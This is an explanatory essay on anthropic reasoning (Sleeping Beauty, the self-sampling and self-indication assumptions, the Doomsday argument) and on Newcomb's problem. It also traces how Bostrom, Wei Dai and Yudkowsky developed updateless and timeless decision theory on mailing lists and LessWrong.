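# Anthropic reasoning and updateless decision theory: exchanges between Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and LessWrong

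## Self-locating belief, decision theory and the two communities

Anthropic reasoning concerns what a person may conclude from the fact that she exists, and how she should reason when she does not know which of several possible observers she is. Decision theory concerns what makes a choice rational. From the late 1990s, two groups worked on questions that involve both subjects: a handful of academics, most of whom came to work at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and a looser group of programmers and self-taught thinkers who wrote on mailing lists and later on the website LessWrong. The academics mostly asked what a person in this position should believe. Several of the programmers wanted a decision rule for an artificial agent, and some of them concluded that a good agent might not adjust its probabilities at all in response to facts about its own existence or location. Their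 proposal, updateless decision theory, has the agent choose the policy that looks best by its original probabilities and then follow it, whatever it later observes.

Both groups kept returning to one small puzzle about a coin and a sleeping woman.

### Sleeping Beauty

Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) gave the puzzle its standard form. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the whole plan in advance, but every waking feels the same and nobody tells her what day it is. When she wakes, how strongly should she believe that the coin landed heads?

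Beauty does not know how the coin landed, which is ordinary ignorance about the world. She also does not know whether it is Monday or Tuesday. If the coin landed tails, both wakings happen in the same world, so she could not work out which one this is even from a complete description of that world. Beliefs about who, where or when one is are called self-locating beliefs.

One answer is that Beauty should still give heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes, as she did on Sunday. She knew then that she would wake at least once, so waking teaches her nothing about the coin. If the coin landed tails, she cannot tell the Monday waking from the Tuesday one, so she splits the 1/2 for tails evenly between them. The probability that it is Monday is then 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

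The rival answer is 1/3. Beauty could be in any of three situations that feel exactly alike: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. To someone outside the experiment, each has a 1/2 chance of occurring, since tails leads to both a Monday and a Tuesday waking. Beauty therefore weights the three equally, and because the weights must add up to 1, each gets 1/3, including the only one in which the coin landed heads.

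Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, links each answer to a general principle. Halfers, who answer 1/2, follow the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). They keep the ordinary probability of each world, then reason as if they were a random observer within that world. Thirders, who answer 1/3, follow the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA). They reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers they might be, in any world still possible. Each waking counts as an observer here.

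| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and it is Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and it is Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and it is Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Monday | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Heads, after she learns that it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The bottom row shows a problem for halfers. Suppose someone tells Beauty that it is Monday. By the usual rule for conditional probability, a halfer divides 1/2 by 3/4 and gets 2/3 for heads. But the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, since they need the result only to decide about Tuesday. The halfer would then be two-thirds confident that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will come up heads.

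Elga argued that Beauty should assign heads a probability of 1/3. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, so "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" must be equally probable. If she learned that it was Monday, she should give the coin even odds, because it could just as well be tossed after she wakes that day, so "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" must also be equally probable. All three possibilities therefore have a probability of 1/3.

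Elga acknowledged that his answer violates Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says that anyone who foresees rationally holding a certain credence tomorrow should already hold it today. On Sunday Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, and she is certain that on Monday it will be 1/3. In between she loses no memories (the drug comes later) and gets no new information, in the sense that nothing she learns rules out a possible world. Elga explained that her place in time has become relevant to the coin. On waking, her credence in heads is 1/2 supposing it is Monday and 0 supposing it is Tuesday, and her overall credence has to be a weighted average of the two. David Lewis, the most prominent halfer, replied in 2001 that without new evidence she should stay at 1/2. He accepted the odd consequence that her credence in heads should rise to 2/3 when she learns it is Monday.

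Armstrong describes the deadlock as a clash among three claims that each look right but cannot all be held: heads has probability 1/2 when Beauty wakes, it has probability 1/2 once she knows it is Monday, and she should update in the ordinary way between the two. Counting frequencies does not settle the matter. If the experiment is run a thousand times, there will be about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so a Beauty who always guesses "tails" is right at two-thirds of her wakings but in only half of the experiments. Asking which of those fractions is the probability more or less repeats the original question. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2019) reports that most philosophers side with the thirders but have not agreed on the best argument for their position.

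Versions of the puzzle existed before 2000. Elga credits the name to Robert Stalnaker, who had seen examples of this kind in unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Elga also cites a 1997 paper by the game theorists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein that set out both answers without choosing between them.

### Observers as samples

Sleeping Beauty is a simplified test case for a wider subject, which is how to reason from filtered evidence. *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom 2002), which gave the field much of its vocabulary, begins with the example of a fishing net. If the net cannot hold fish shorter than six inches, we cannot learn anything about the smaller fish in the pond from a catch of a hundred longer ones. Evidence can also be filtered without any instrument, because every observation requires an observer. Bostrom calls the resulting bias an observation selection effect.

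His plainest example is life on Earth. Anyone who asks how easily intelligent life arises on planets like ours must live on a planet where it did arise, however rare such planets are. Its presence here therefore fits equally well with the hypothesis that it arises easily and the hypothesis that it rarely does, so long as both predict intelligent life somewhere. Even polling every intelligent species in the universe would not help, because all of them would report that life had evolved on their planet too.

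Correcting for such effects requires a rule that connects what the world is like to what one should expect one's own situation to be. Bostrom's starting point for this rule is SSA. In his wording, one should reason as if one were a random sample from all the observers in one's reference class. The "as if" only fixes certain conditional probabilities; he does not suppose that a physical process randomly assigned people to their places. The reference class is the set of observers from which one treats oneself as drawn, and nearly all the difficulty of SSA concerns this class.

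Bostrom's Incubator thought experiment shows why. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. On one outcome it makes a single man, who has a black beard. On the other it makes two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The rooms are dark at first, and the men know how the machine works. While the light is off, a man using SSA gives the single-man outcome a probability of 1/2. When the light comes on and he sees that his beard is black, he raises this to 2/3, because a black beard was certain if the machine made one man but had only a 1/2 chance if it made two. A man using SIA starts at 1/3, because the other outcome contains twice as many people he might be, and he moves to 1/2 when he sees the black beard. The probabilities are the same in Sleeping Beauty before and after she learns that it is Monday.

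If the machine puts a rock in the second room instead of the white-bearded man, the black-bearded man learns nothing from his beard, because nobody waking in the dark could think he might be the rock. Even under SSA, he should stay at 1/2. His belief about the coin therefore depends on what the other room would have held, although he knows he is not in it. Rocks, armchairs and bacteria are easy to leave out of the reference class, but Bostrom is much less sure about a gifted chimpanzee or a Neanderthal. With one of those in the second room, the probability the man should assign to the coin toss depends on whether the reference class includes it.

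SIA avoids this difficulty because the man's credence ends at 1/2 whether or not the chimpanzee counts. If it counts, the two-occupant outcome starts with double weight, but the man halves that weight when he learns he is not the chimpanzee. If it doesn't count, his weights don't change. Armstrong requires only that the reference class include every state the observer could be in, for all he knows.

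Bostrom and Armstrong use "SIA" differently, which has caused a fair amount of confusion. For Bostrom it is a premise added to SSA: given that you exist, you should, other things being equal, favour hypotheses on which many observers exist. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković make this exact by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it contains. In Sleeping Beauty, that premise raises the probability of tails to 2/3, and SSA divides the 2/3 between Monday and Tuesday. Armstrong uses "SIA" for the whole procedure, which Bostrom would write as SSA+SIA, because that has become the usual meaning in discussions and at conferences. Armstrong's SIA and Bostrom's SSA+SIA give the same probabilities. But when Bostrom rejects SIA, he rejects the multiplication and keeps the sampling, and a reader used to Armstrong's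 definition could easily think he rejects both. Below, "SIA" has Armstrong's meaning unless otherwise noted.

### The Doomsday argument and the Presumptuous Philosopher

Each principle has implications that are hard to accept when it is applied to real populations. For SSA, the implication is the Doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter originated and the philosopher John Leslie developed at length. By Bostrom's figure, someone alive at the start of this century is roughly the 60 billionth human to be born. He compares the hypothesis that there will have been 200 billion humans in all with the hypothesis that there will have been 200 trillion. The ordinary evidence about wars, plagues and asteroids might give the smaller total a probability of 5% and the larger 95%. If you are a random sample from all humans, your chance of having exactly your birth rank is one in 200 billion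 on the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion, a thousand times less, on the second. The odds therefore go from 5:95 to 5,000:95, which raises the probability of the smaller total from 5% to about 98% without any new evidence about wars or asteroids. Leslie stressed that the argument only shifts probabilities, so someone who starts out extremely confident in a long future may remain fairly confident. He took the argument as a reason for greater caution about the risks.

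SIA exactly cancels the shift. It multiplies the weight of the larger total by a thousand, because that total contains a thousand times as many people one might be, and conditioning on birth rank then divides the weight by a thousand. This would be a good reason to adopt SIA if it had no strange results of its own, but Bostrom offers the Presumptuous Philosopher as a counterexample. Physicists in the year 2100 have narrowed the theories of everything down to two. The first implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, the second a trillion trillion trillion, and the physical evidence favors neither. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment that will decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother. He argues from his own existence that the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely, because it has a trillion times as many observers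 he might be. Birth rank cannot cancel this shift, because neither he nor the physicists know how many observers elsewhere in the cosmos came before them. Under SSA, with all observers in the reference class, the two theories remain equally likely, and the physicists still have reason to run the experiment.

The two cases have a lot in common. Consider a version of Sleeping Beauty in which tails brings a million wakings instead of two. When a thirder wakes, she is almost certain of tails, at odds of a million to one. A halfer who wakes still thinks heads and tails equally likely, but if she then learns that this is the first waking, she becomes almost certain of heads, at about the same odds. Katja Grace, who drew attention to this symmetry in *The Unpresumptuous Philosopher*, notes that one must be very sure of the coin either before learning this or after, and that the thirder's position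 here is virtually the Presumptuous Philosopher's. The halfer's certainty comes from being early in a series that might have been very long, as in the Doomsday argument. So a dislike of extreme confidence is not by itself a strong reason to choose one principle over the other. Bostrom found both results unacceptable and looked for a theory that would avoid them.

### Newcomb's problem and the trouble with copies

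Even if Beauty knew the right probability, she might not know how to act on it, because theories of rational choice disagree about cases in which several people, or several wakings of one person, are bound to make the same choice. That disagreement goes back to a different puzzle.

The Californian physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), it reached the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). In the problem, a being has predicted your choices many times and has never, so far as you know, been wrong. In front of you are a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing (Schmidtz and Wright, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, 2008). You must decide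 whether to take both boxes or only the opaque one. The being has already made its prediction and filled the boxes. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had chosen them. The value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that one performs the act. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If you take only the opaque box, the probability that it contains the million is 0.99, so the act is worth $990,000. If you take both boxes, that probability is 0.01, so the act is worth $10,000 plus the certain $1,000, or $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking only the opaque box, and it would do so for any predictor more than 50.05% accurate. *Two-boxing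 is irrational* defends the conclusion in its title starting from conditional credences of this kind, with a nearly infallible predictor.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they bring about. For the causal theorist, outcomes must depend on acts in a way that is causal "rather than merely evidential", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts it. In Newcomb's problem, your choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box. Let p be your probability that the box contains $1,000,000. Taking only the opaque box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the causal theorist takes both.

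Philosophers have debated Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years, and both sides have a case. A friend who could see into the opaque box would tell you to take both boxes, whatever she saw, and it seems perverse to ignore advice you know she would give. But people who take only the opaque box mostly leave with a million dollars, while people who take both mostly leave with a thousand. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards a certain kind of irrationality, and that the contents of the box are already fixed by the time anyone chooses.

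CDT and EDT also disagree in cases with identical copies, which don't require a far-fetched, nearly infallible predictor. In one such case, two exact copies of one person are in identical rooms, each with a button. Pressing it costs the presser $1 and gives the other copy $10. Each copy cares only about her own money. A copy who follows CDT reasons that pressing would only lose her $1, since she can't affect what the other copy does. She doesn't press, neither does the other copy, and both get nothing. A copy who follows EDT reasons that the other has the same brain and the same evidence, so the other will almost certainly do whatever she does. She expects to be $9 better off if she presses, so both copies press and both gain.

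The drug makes Sleeping Beauty's Monday and Tuesday selves effectively copies of each other, so whenever she has to act, she can be confident that they will decide alike. Under CDT she ignores her other self's decision because she does not cause it, while under EDT she counts it. Armstrong points out that her probabilities therefore cannot be inferred from her behaviour alone. A Beauty who uses SSA with EDT will generally act like one who uses SIA with CDT, because the first thinks tails no likelier than heads but counts her decision twice if the coin landed tails, while the second counts it once but thinks tails twice as likely. If that is right, the fifty-year argument over Newcomb's problem and the argument over whether Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 or 1/3 are partly about the same thing, and settling the probability would not be enough to settle how she should act.

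### Oxford, Overcoming Bias and the Singularity Institute

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, began publishing on these questions as a doctoral student in the late 1990s. His *Anthropic Bias* came out in a Routledge series of outstanding dissertations edited by Nozick, whom he thanks in the book for encouraging rapid publication. He also thanks the John Templeton Foundation for a grant that helped fund large parts of the work. This was ordinary professional philosophy, and parts of the book had already appeared in journals such as *Mind* and *Synthese*. *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (Bostrom 2002), a *Journal of Philosophy* article on how observations can test theories of a very large universe, gives his address as Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

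In 2005 Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a small research centre at Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, and he directed it until it closed in 2024. His most relevant colleagues here were Anders Sandberg, who had trained in computational neuroscience, and Stuart Armstrong, who had trained in mathematics. Neither had come from philosophy, but the institute employed both to work on problems of this sort.

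The institute also sponsored Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning that opened in late 2006. Its two main writers were Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote an essay there nearly every day for long stretches. In 2009 those essays became the initial content of LessWrong, a new site where anyone could register, post, comment and vote.

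Yudkowsky had no university degree or academic post. In 2000 he had co-founded the Singularity Institute (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013), a charity funded by donations, which paid him to work on how to build safe artificial intelligence. That work led him to decision theory because it raised the question of what procedure such a machine should use to choose. Although he was a paid researcher, he could fairly be called an amateur by philosophers' standards, and the term fits most of the people who argued with him on LessWrong even better. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, was a programmer known for his work in cryptography. He held no research post in philosophy and presented his ideas on mailing lists and in blog posts.

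The professional and amateur communities overlapped. Armstrong posted on LessWrong while he held his Oxford job. His 2017 paper gives a philosophy-faculty e-mail address and cites Lewis, Elga and Nozick's successors in the journals. He calls his theory the anthropic version of updateless decision theory, for which a footnote cites a page on the LessWrong wiki.

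## Bostrom's theory and Wei Dai's mailing list, 1998–2008

Bostrom's case for SSA begins with examples where it is hard to see how else to reason. One of them, the Dungeon, appears in his 2001 *Synthese* article, *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*. The world is a prison of a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners know this but cannot see the outside of their own cells. Bostrom thinks each prisoner should be 90% confident that his cell is blue, and if they all bet on blue, ninety of them win. The argument requires only that a prisoner has no other information about the colour of his own cell.

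His other argument is that cosmologists need something like SSA to test their theories. Bostrom notes that the theories cosmologists favoured around 2002 imply an infinite universe. In an infinite universe, chance will somewhere produce observers with any given experience, including astronomers whose instruments all mislead them in the same way. Suppose we measure the background radiation left over from the Big Bang at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. A theory that puts the true figure much higher or lower still implies that somebody gets a reading of 2.7, so the fact that somebody got it cannot count against that theory. Under SSA the relevant fact is that *we* got it, which is likely if most observers get that reading and very unlikely if only a small misled minority do.

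Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, disputed that these freak observers force anyone to accept SSA. He proposed conditioning on every detail one remembers and asking how likely it is, under each theory, that anyone has exactly those memories. This works unless the universe is so large that someone is bound to have them whichever theory is true, which is the case Bostrom was worried about.

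Bostrom had an objection to SIA that was older than the Presumptuous Philosopher. Under SIA, a hypothesis with infinitely many observers would take all the probability if it had any to begin with, so one could be certain, before looking at any evidence, that the world contains infinitely many people. Bostrom said in 1999 that this "seems wrong", although in an exchange of September 1997 he had said it would be wonderful to believe SIA because it would refute the Doomsday argument.

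### Lazy Adam and the world government

SSA also has problems, and Bostrom himself found the worst of them. In his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, he called some of its consequences more counterintuitive than the Doomsday argument.

Adam and Eve are the only people so far. They know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants, and they have a foolproof way of conceiving one. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Adam then sits down to wait for the deer.

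Suppose the ordinary chance of a wounded deer coming is one in a thousand, and having a child would lead to two billion people in all. If the deer comes, only two people will ever live, so Adam was certain to be one of the first two. If it doesn't come, SSA treats him as a random sample from all two billion, so his chance of being one of the first two is one in a billion. The odds on the deer start at 1 to 999, and multiplying the 999 by one in a billion makes them about a million to one in favour. Under SSA, Adam can therefore be almost certain that the deer will come.

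In Bostrom's UN++ thought experiment, a world government uses the same trick. Astronomers estimate that each of several dangerous gamma-ray bursts has a 90% chance of happening. The government resolves to found enough space colonies for each burst that happens to multiply the total number of humans many times over. If humans are the only observers, its officials can then be confident that the bursts won't happen.

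Bostrom denied that Adam has any power over deer. Adam's plan doesn't cause the deer to come, and he need not believe that it would have stayed away if he had made no plan. If SSA is right, Adam has unusual evidence about an ordinary chance event. This is a fair reply to the charge of magic, but it still leaves the odds at a million to one in favor of a limping deer appearing. A theory that implies Adam should skip hunting on that basis has a problem even if no magic is involved.

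In 2000 Matthew Donald, a Cambridge researcher who worked on quantum theory, asked Bostrom about a related case: should Eve conclude from being the second human that she can't become pregnant, or that a catastrophe is about to kill everyone? Bostrom answered that it depends on which she thought more likely beforehand. He said that being the second human is more probable if there are only ever two observers than if there are billions, but only if all those observers belong in one reference class, "which I would question".

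### Observer-moments

To make use of that doubt, Bostrom divided each observer's life into brief stretches called observer-moments. His Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSA) says that each observer-moment should reason as if it were a random sample from the observer-moments in its reference class.

Bostrom had been counting moments rather than just observers since at least August 1998, at first to answer an objection to the Doomsday argument. The objection was that if people come to live for a very long time and have few children, the future could be long without containing many more people. Bostrom replied that it would still contain many more moments. When someone asked why age should matter, he said he was not sure it did, but offered the case of a man who has ten minutes of amnesia every morning for a year. During those minutes the man doesn't know which morning it is. Because he is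 the same observer every morning, a rule that samples only whole observers gives him no way to estimate which one it is.

*Anthropic Bias* turns SSSA into a formula. Each possible observer-moment that has your present evidence gets a weight, which is the prior probability of its world divided by the number of moments in that world that belong to its reference class. The probability of a hypothesis is the total weight of the moments for which it is true, divided by the total weight of all the moments that have your evidence. Bostrom can limit the strange results because different moments may have different reference classes.

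In the Incubator, for instance, suppose the moments in the dark form one class and the moments of men who have seen that their beard is black form another. In the dark, the one-man world has a single moment with weight 1/2, and the two-man world has two with weight 1/4 each, so the probability of heads is 1/2. Once the light is on, each world contains one black-bearded man, who is the only member of his class there, and the probability is still 1/2. Neither SSA nor SIA gives 1/2 at both stages. Adam's case works the same way. If the moments of his billions of descendants are not in his class, his early position is no more surprising with them than without them, and the probability of the deer appearing returns to one in a thousand. The drawback is that a man in the Incubator doesn't reach his second answer by updating his first in the ordinary way when he learns the colour of his beard.

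Bostrom couldn't limit the reference class to subjectively identical observer-moments, because of the freak observers. If astronomers who read 2.7 degrees are compared only with others who read 2.7 degrees, then on the wrong theory the few deluded observers with that reading make up the whole class, and the reading again fails to count against the theory. So the class has to be wide enough for cosmological readings to count as evidence, and narrow enough to handle the Adam case. Bostrom gave no rule for fixing the boundary, and he allowed that the choice might be partly a matter of judgement, like the choice of prior probabilities. The difficulty is that his main guide to the boundary is the same set of cases he wants the theory to decide. Donald (2000) admired the thesis but thought it left two crucial questions open: what counts as an observer, and why the self-sampling assumption should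 be true.

### The Extropians and the everything-list

Donald's remarks reached Bostrom through a mailing list that Wei Dai had started in 1998. By then the two men had been arguing for some months on another list, run for the Extropians, a group enthusiastic about radical future technology.

Dai introduced himself there in September 1997 with a puzzle, which Yudkowsky (1997) quoted in his reply the next day. An experimenter gives you a sleeping pill and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he makes an exact duplicate of you and wakes you both in identical rooms. What is the probability that you are the clone? The puzzle is a version of Sleeping Beauty with copying in place of amnesia, and it predates Elga's paper by three years. The answer is 1/4 under SSA and 1/3 under SIA.

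Bostrom joined the thread, linked the puzzle to the Doomsday argument and asked whether anyone could solve the reference class problem. Dai (1997) found the copying case attractive because the reference class was obviously your potential clones. He also saw that one of the two sets of answers required something like SIA. Hal Finney, another regular, noticed that cloning changes what a bet is worth, so it can be rational to take a bet that gives the other side an expected profit. Bostrom added that this depends on whether the clones value money that goes to other clones. The future founders of the Future of Humanity Institute and LessWrong, and the future inventor of updateless decision theory, were therefore already discussing copies and bets with each other in 1997.

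In *ANNOUNCE*, Dai (1998) invited people to join a new mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. Members called it the everything-list. Dai's short reading list began with a paper by Bostrom on the Doomsday argument, followed by work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark. Bostrom was an active member, posting first from the London School of Economics and later from Yale. Maloney (1999) revived a thread from the previous year about prediction, naming Dai, Bostrom and Finney as its main contributors and judging that they had never resolved it.

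If every possible universe exists, probability becomes hard to interpret. A coin that can land either way does land both ways, so one can be uncertain only about where one is in reality. In April 1998, Bostrom tried to show that ordinary predictions still hold in this case. In his example, an experimenter tosses two coins, looks only at the first, and is then duplicated if both show heads. Across the universes, three people remember the first coin landing heads, and two of them are about to find that the second did too. Bostrom concluded that such a person should assign probability 2/3 to the second coin having landed heads. SIA gives the same answer, but his argument did not assume SIA. When all the outcomes are real, the extra copy is one more actual person to be sampled from, so SIA and SSA differ much less.

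Choice was a harder problem. Dai asked what it could mean for a decision to have effects if no version of the whole ensemble exists in which one decides differently. Bostrom asked why there couldn't be such a version. They had already argued over an arrangement in which an experimenter kills himself in every branch of the quantum universe where he ends up poor, so that all his surviving selves are rich. Dai thought any theory that recommends this must be wrong. Bostrom replied that what is rational depends on one's goals. Someone who cared only about the average prosperity of his future selves might well kill the poorest 99% of them, but most people also care how many there are.

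In March 1999, Dai posed a different kind of puzzle to the Extropians. Of twenty people, ten have the numbers 0 to 9, and the other ten all have the 100!-th digit of pi. You know only your own number. Should you guess that it is the digit? Bostrom (1999) said yes, by SSA. If your number is the digit, eleven people have it, and if not, only you do, so the probability that it is the digit rises from 10% to 55%. Dai thought that replacing coin tosses with digits of pi made SIA more obviously true as well. To avoid the conclusion that there are certainly infinitely many observers, Dai (1999) suggested that one's existence is evidence for a large total *measure* of observer-moments, not a large number of them. This measure is roughly the fraction of the universe that consists of observers.

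### Weighting observers by program length

Dai took his definition of measure from the theory of computation. If a computer reads random bits until it has a complete program, a particular program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The universal distribution gives every possible output a weight equal to the total probability of the programs that print it, so outputs with short descriptions get most of the weight. The first option Dai (1998) listed in *possibilities for I and Q* was that an observer-moment, written as a string of bits, has a probability proportional to this weight. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* places the full proposal in a message of 21 January 1999. It later became known as UDASSA, for the universal distribution plus the "absolute self-selection assumption", the list's term for sampling from all observer-moments. Some members preferred a "relative" version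 that samples only from the moments that could come next for you. Standish (2000) pointed out that both were cases of Bostrom's SSSA with different reference classes.

A program that printed an observer-moment bit by bit would be enormous. Dai assumed that the shortest program usually has two parts. The first computes a whole universe from its laws, and the second specifies where in that universe to find the moment. If the laws take 1,000 bits and the location 300, the moment has a weight of about 2⁻¹³⁰⁰. A moment that takes ten more bits to locate has about a thousandth of that weight. Because the location adds to the program's length, the theory does not imply that you are most likely living inside a program that just counts upwards forever. Such a program is tiny and will eventually print a number that encodes your present experience, but specifying that number takes about as many bits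 as writing out the experience.

This approach has advantages over Bostrom's theory. Nobody has to decide whether a chimpanzee belongs in the reference class, and because the weights of all possible strings add up to no more than 1, infinitely many observers cannot outweigh everything else. It also has serious problems. The weights depend on which computer one starts with, and no procedure can calculate them exactly. The idea that the shortest program splits neatly into a world and a location is only a guess. Two people with identical experiences in the same world can get very different weights just because one of them is easier to locate, which is a strange reason for thinking that you are probably that one.

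### From belief to choice

In February 2001, Dai (2001) wrote in *no need for anthropic reasoning* that the reference class was a serious problem, but that perhaps one could act well without solving it. He imagined an oracle with no consciousness, built to promote some goal by answering questions. Most proposals would exclude it from the reference class, but it can still choose its answers. It searches all possible worlds for instances of itself that are considering the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen if all of them gave that answer, and then it gives the one with the best result. People can do the same. Someone facing a bet on a coin knows that there are instances of her in both heads-worlds and tails-worlds, so she can compare the results of all of them accepting with the results of all of them refusing, without needing a probability that her own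 coin landed heads.

Jacques Mallah, a physicist on the list, objected that she still has to know how much measure each kind of world has, and that this ratio functions as a probability. He also thought that anthropic reasoning is for finding things out, whereas decision theory is for getting what one wants. Dai disagreed with the second point, replying that unless beliefs affect action, nothing constrains them and "you might as well believe anything". Mallah's first point is harder to answer. In a later thread, *relevance of the real measure* (2001), Finney insisted that measure governs what one will actually experience and cannot be treated as a free parameter.

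Dai himself took time to get used to the new approach. In June 2002 he announced in a subject line that the self-sampling assumption was incorrect, then retracted the claim later that month. Dai (2002) explained that he had forgotten that copies' choices interact. In his example, two copies of a person each choose option 1 or option 2. Option 1 wins the person a good television if copy A chooses it and a stereo if copy B does. Option 2 wins a worse television if A chooses it and the good television if B does. Suppose the person prefers even the worse television to a stereo but has no use for two televisions. A copy who thinks he is equally likely to be A or B, and considers only the prize from his own choice, will pick option 2. Both copies then do so, and the person gets two televisions instead of a television and a stereo, because each copy ignored the other's prize and not because he assigned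 even odds to being A or B.

Dai had given up UDASSA by 2007 and explained why in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai, 2007), using a case in which belief and choice conflict. A mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer, from which you will never escape. He throws a ten-sided die and will support your family if you guess correctly whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes ninety more copies of you before you answer, and because the copies are identical, they all answer alike. If the ten outcomes are treated as equally real, there are a hundred of you, ninety-one of whom live where the die landed on 0. Sampling from observer-moments therefore makes you 91% confident of 0. Yet your family gets the money in one outcome out of ten if you guess 0, and in nine out of ten if you guess "not 0".

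Dai's 2001 procedure reaches "not 0" without the 91% belief. A defender of the belief can say, perhaps rightly, that it is fine and that the mistake is letting each copy act as if it alone decided the prize, but the defender then needs a further rule for turning the belief into a choice. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai called anthropic reasoning "my original reason to start thinking in the 'updateless' direction". The same approach turned out to work on other problems, including Newcomb's. He set it out on LessWrong in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where the agent is an AI that finds every place in the world where its own program runs on the same input, and picks the output it prefers for all of them.

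## Timeless and updateless decision theory on LessWrong, 2009–2010

Dai wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* partly out of impatience with Yudkowsky, who had been mentioning his own timeless decision theory (TDT) without publishing it. One reader complained beneath Dai's post that nobody else could know what the name referred to. Yudkowsky responded within days with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, posted on 19 August 2009, which lists the ideas from which a well-read person could rebuild the theory. A long paper followed in 2010. TDT and Dai's theory, soon named updateless decision theory (UDT), both treat an agent's choice as the output of a computation that may be running in several places. They differ over whether the agent should take account of what it has observed before choosing.

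### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky starts with an example that involves no choice, in which a calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both about to multiply 123 by 456. You know exactly how each one works and what state it is in, but you have not done the multiplication yourself. Yudkowsky relies on Judea Pearl's theory of causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Under this theory, once you know all the causes of two events and have observed none of their common effects, learning about one event should not change what you expect of the other. The two displays ought therefore to be independent. Yet if someone tells you that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too, before any signal could cross between the planets.

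He concludes that the diagram lacks a node for the answer to the multiplication. The displays all depend on that answer, which you had not observed, and your uncertainty about it works like uncertainty about a hidden common cause. If the calculators were slightly unreliable, and two showed 56,088 while the third showed 56,086, you would treat the readings as ordinary evidence about the right answer. Uncertainty about what follows from things you already know is called logical uncertainty.

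An agent making a decision is also carrying out a computation, and until it finishes it does not know the output. TDT gives that output a node in the diagram and then proceeds in four steps:

1. Draw arrows from the output node to everything that depends on it. This includes the agent's own act, the acts of any exact copies, and the forecast of anyone who has worked out what the agent's computation will produce.
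2. Fill in what the agent knows about the rest of the world, including the starting state of its own computation.
3. For each possible act, set the output node to that act. Recalculate everything downstream of the node and leave everything else as it was.
4. Perform the act whose results are best on average.

In Yudkowsky's formula, the agent picks the act A with the highest value of

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe).

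The sum is over all outcomes O, where U(O) is how much the agent values outcome O and the boxed arrow means "if the first were true, the second would be true". Causal decision theory uses much the same formula, but sets the agent's physical act instead of the computation that produces it.

That change reverses the verdict in Newcomb's problem. The predictor has studied the agent, so its prediction depends on the same computation as the agent's choice. In the causal diagram, arrows run from the computation to both the agent's act and the prediction, and from the prediction to the money. A causal theorist treats the choice as setting only the act and leaves the prediction fixed, so the extra $1,000 always looks like a gain. An agent using TDT treats the choice as setting the computation's output. If the output is "one box", the predictor almost certainly predicted that and put the million in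 the opaque box. If the output is "both", the opaque box is almost certainly empty. Each act therefore has the same expected value as under EDT, and the agent takes one box. Nothing has to travel backwards in time, because the prediction and the choice agree for the same reason that the two calculators do.

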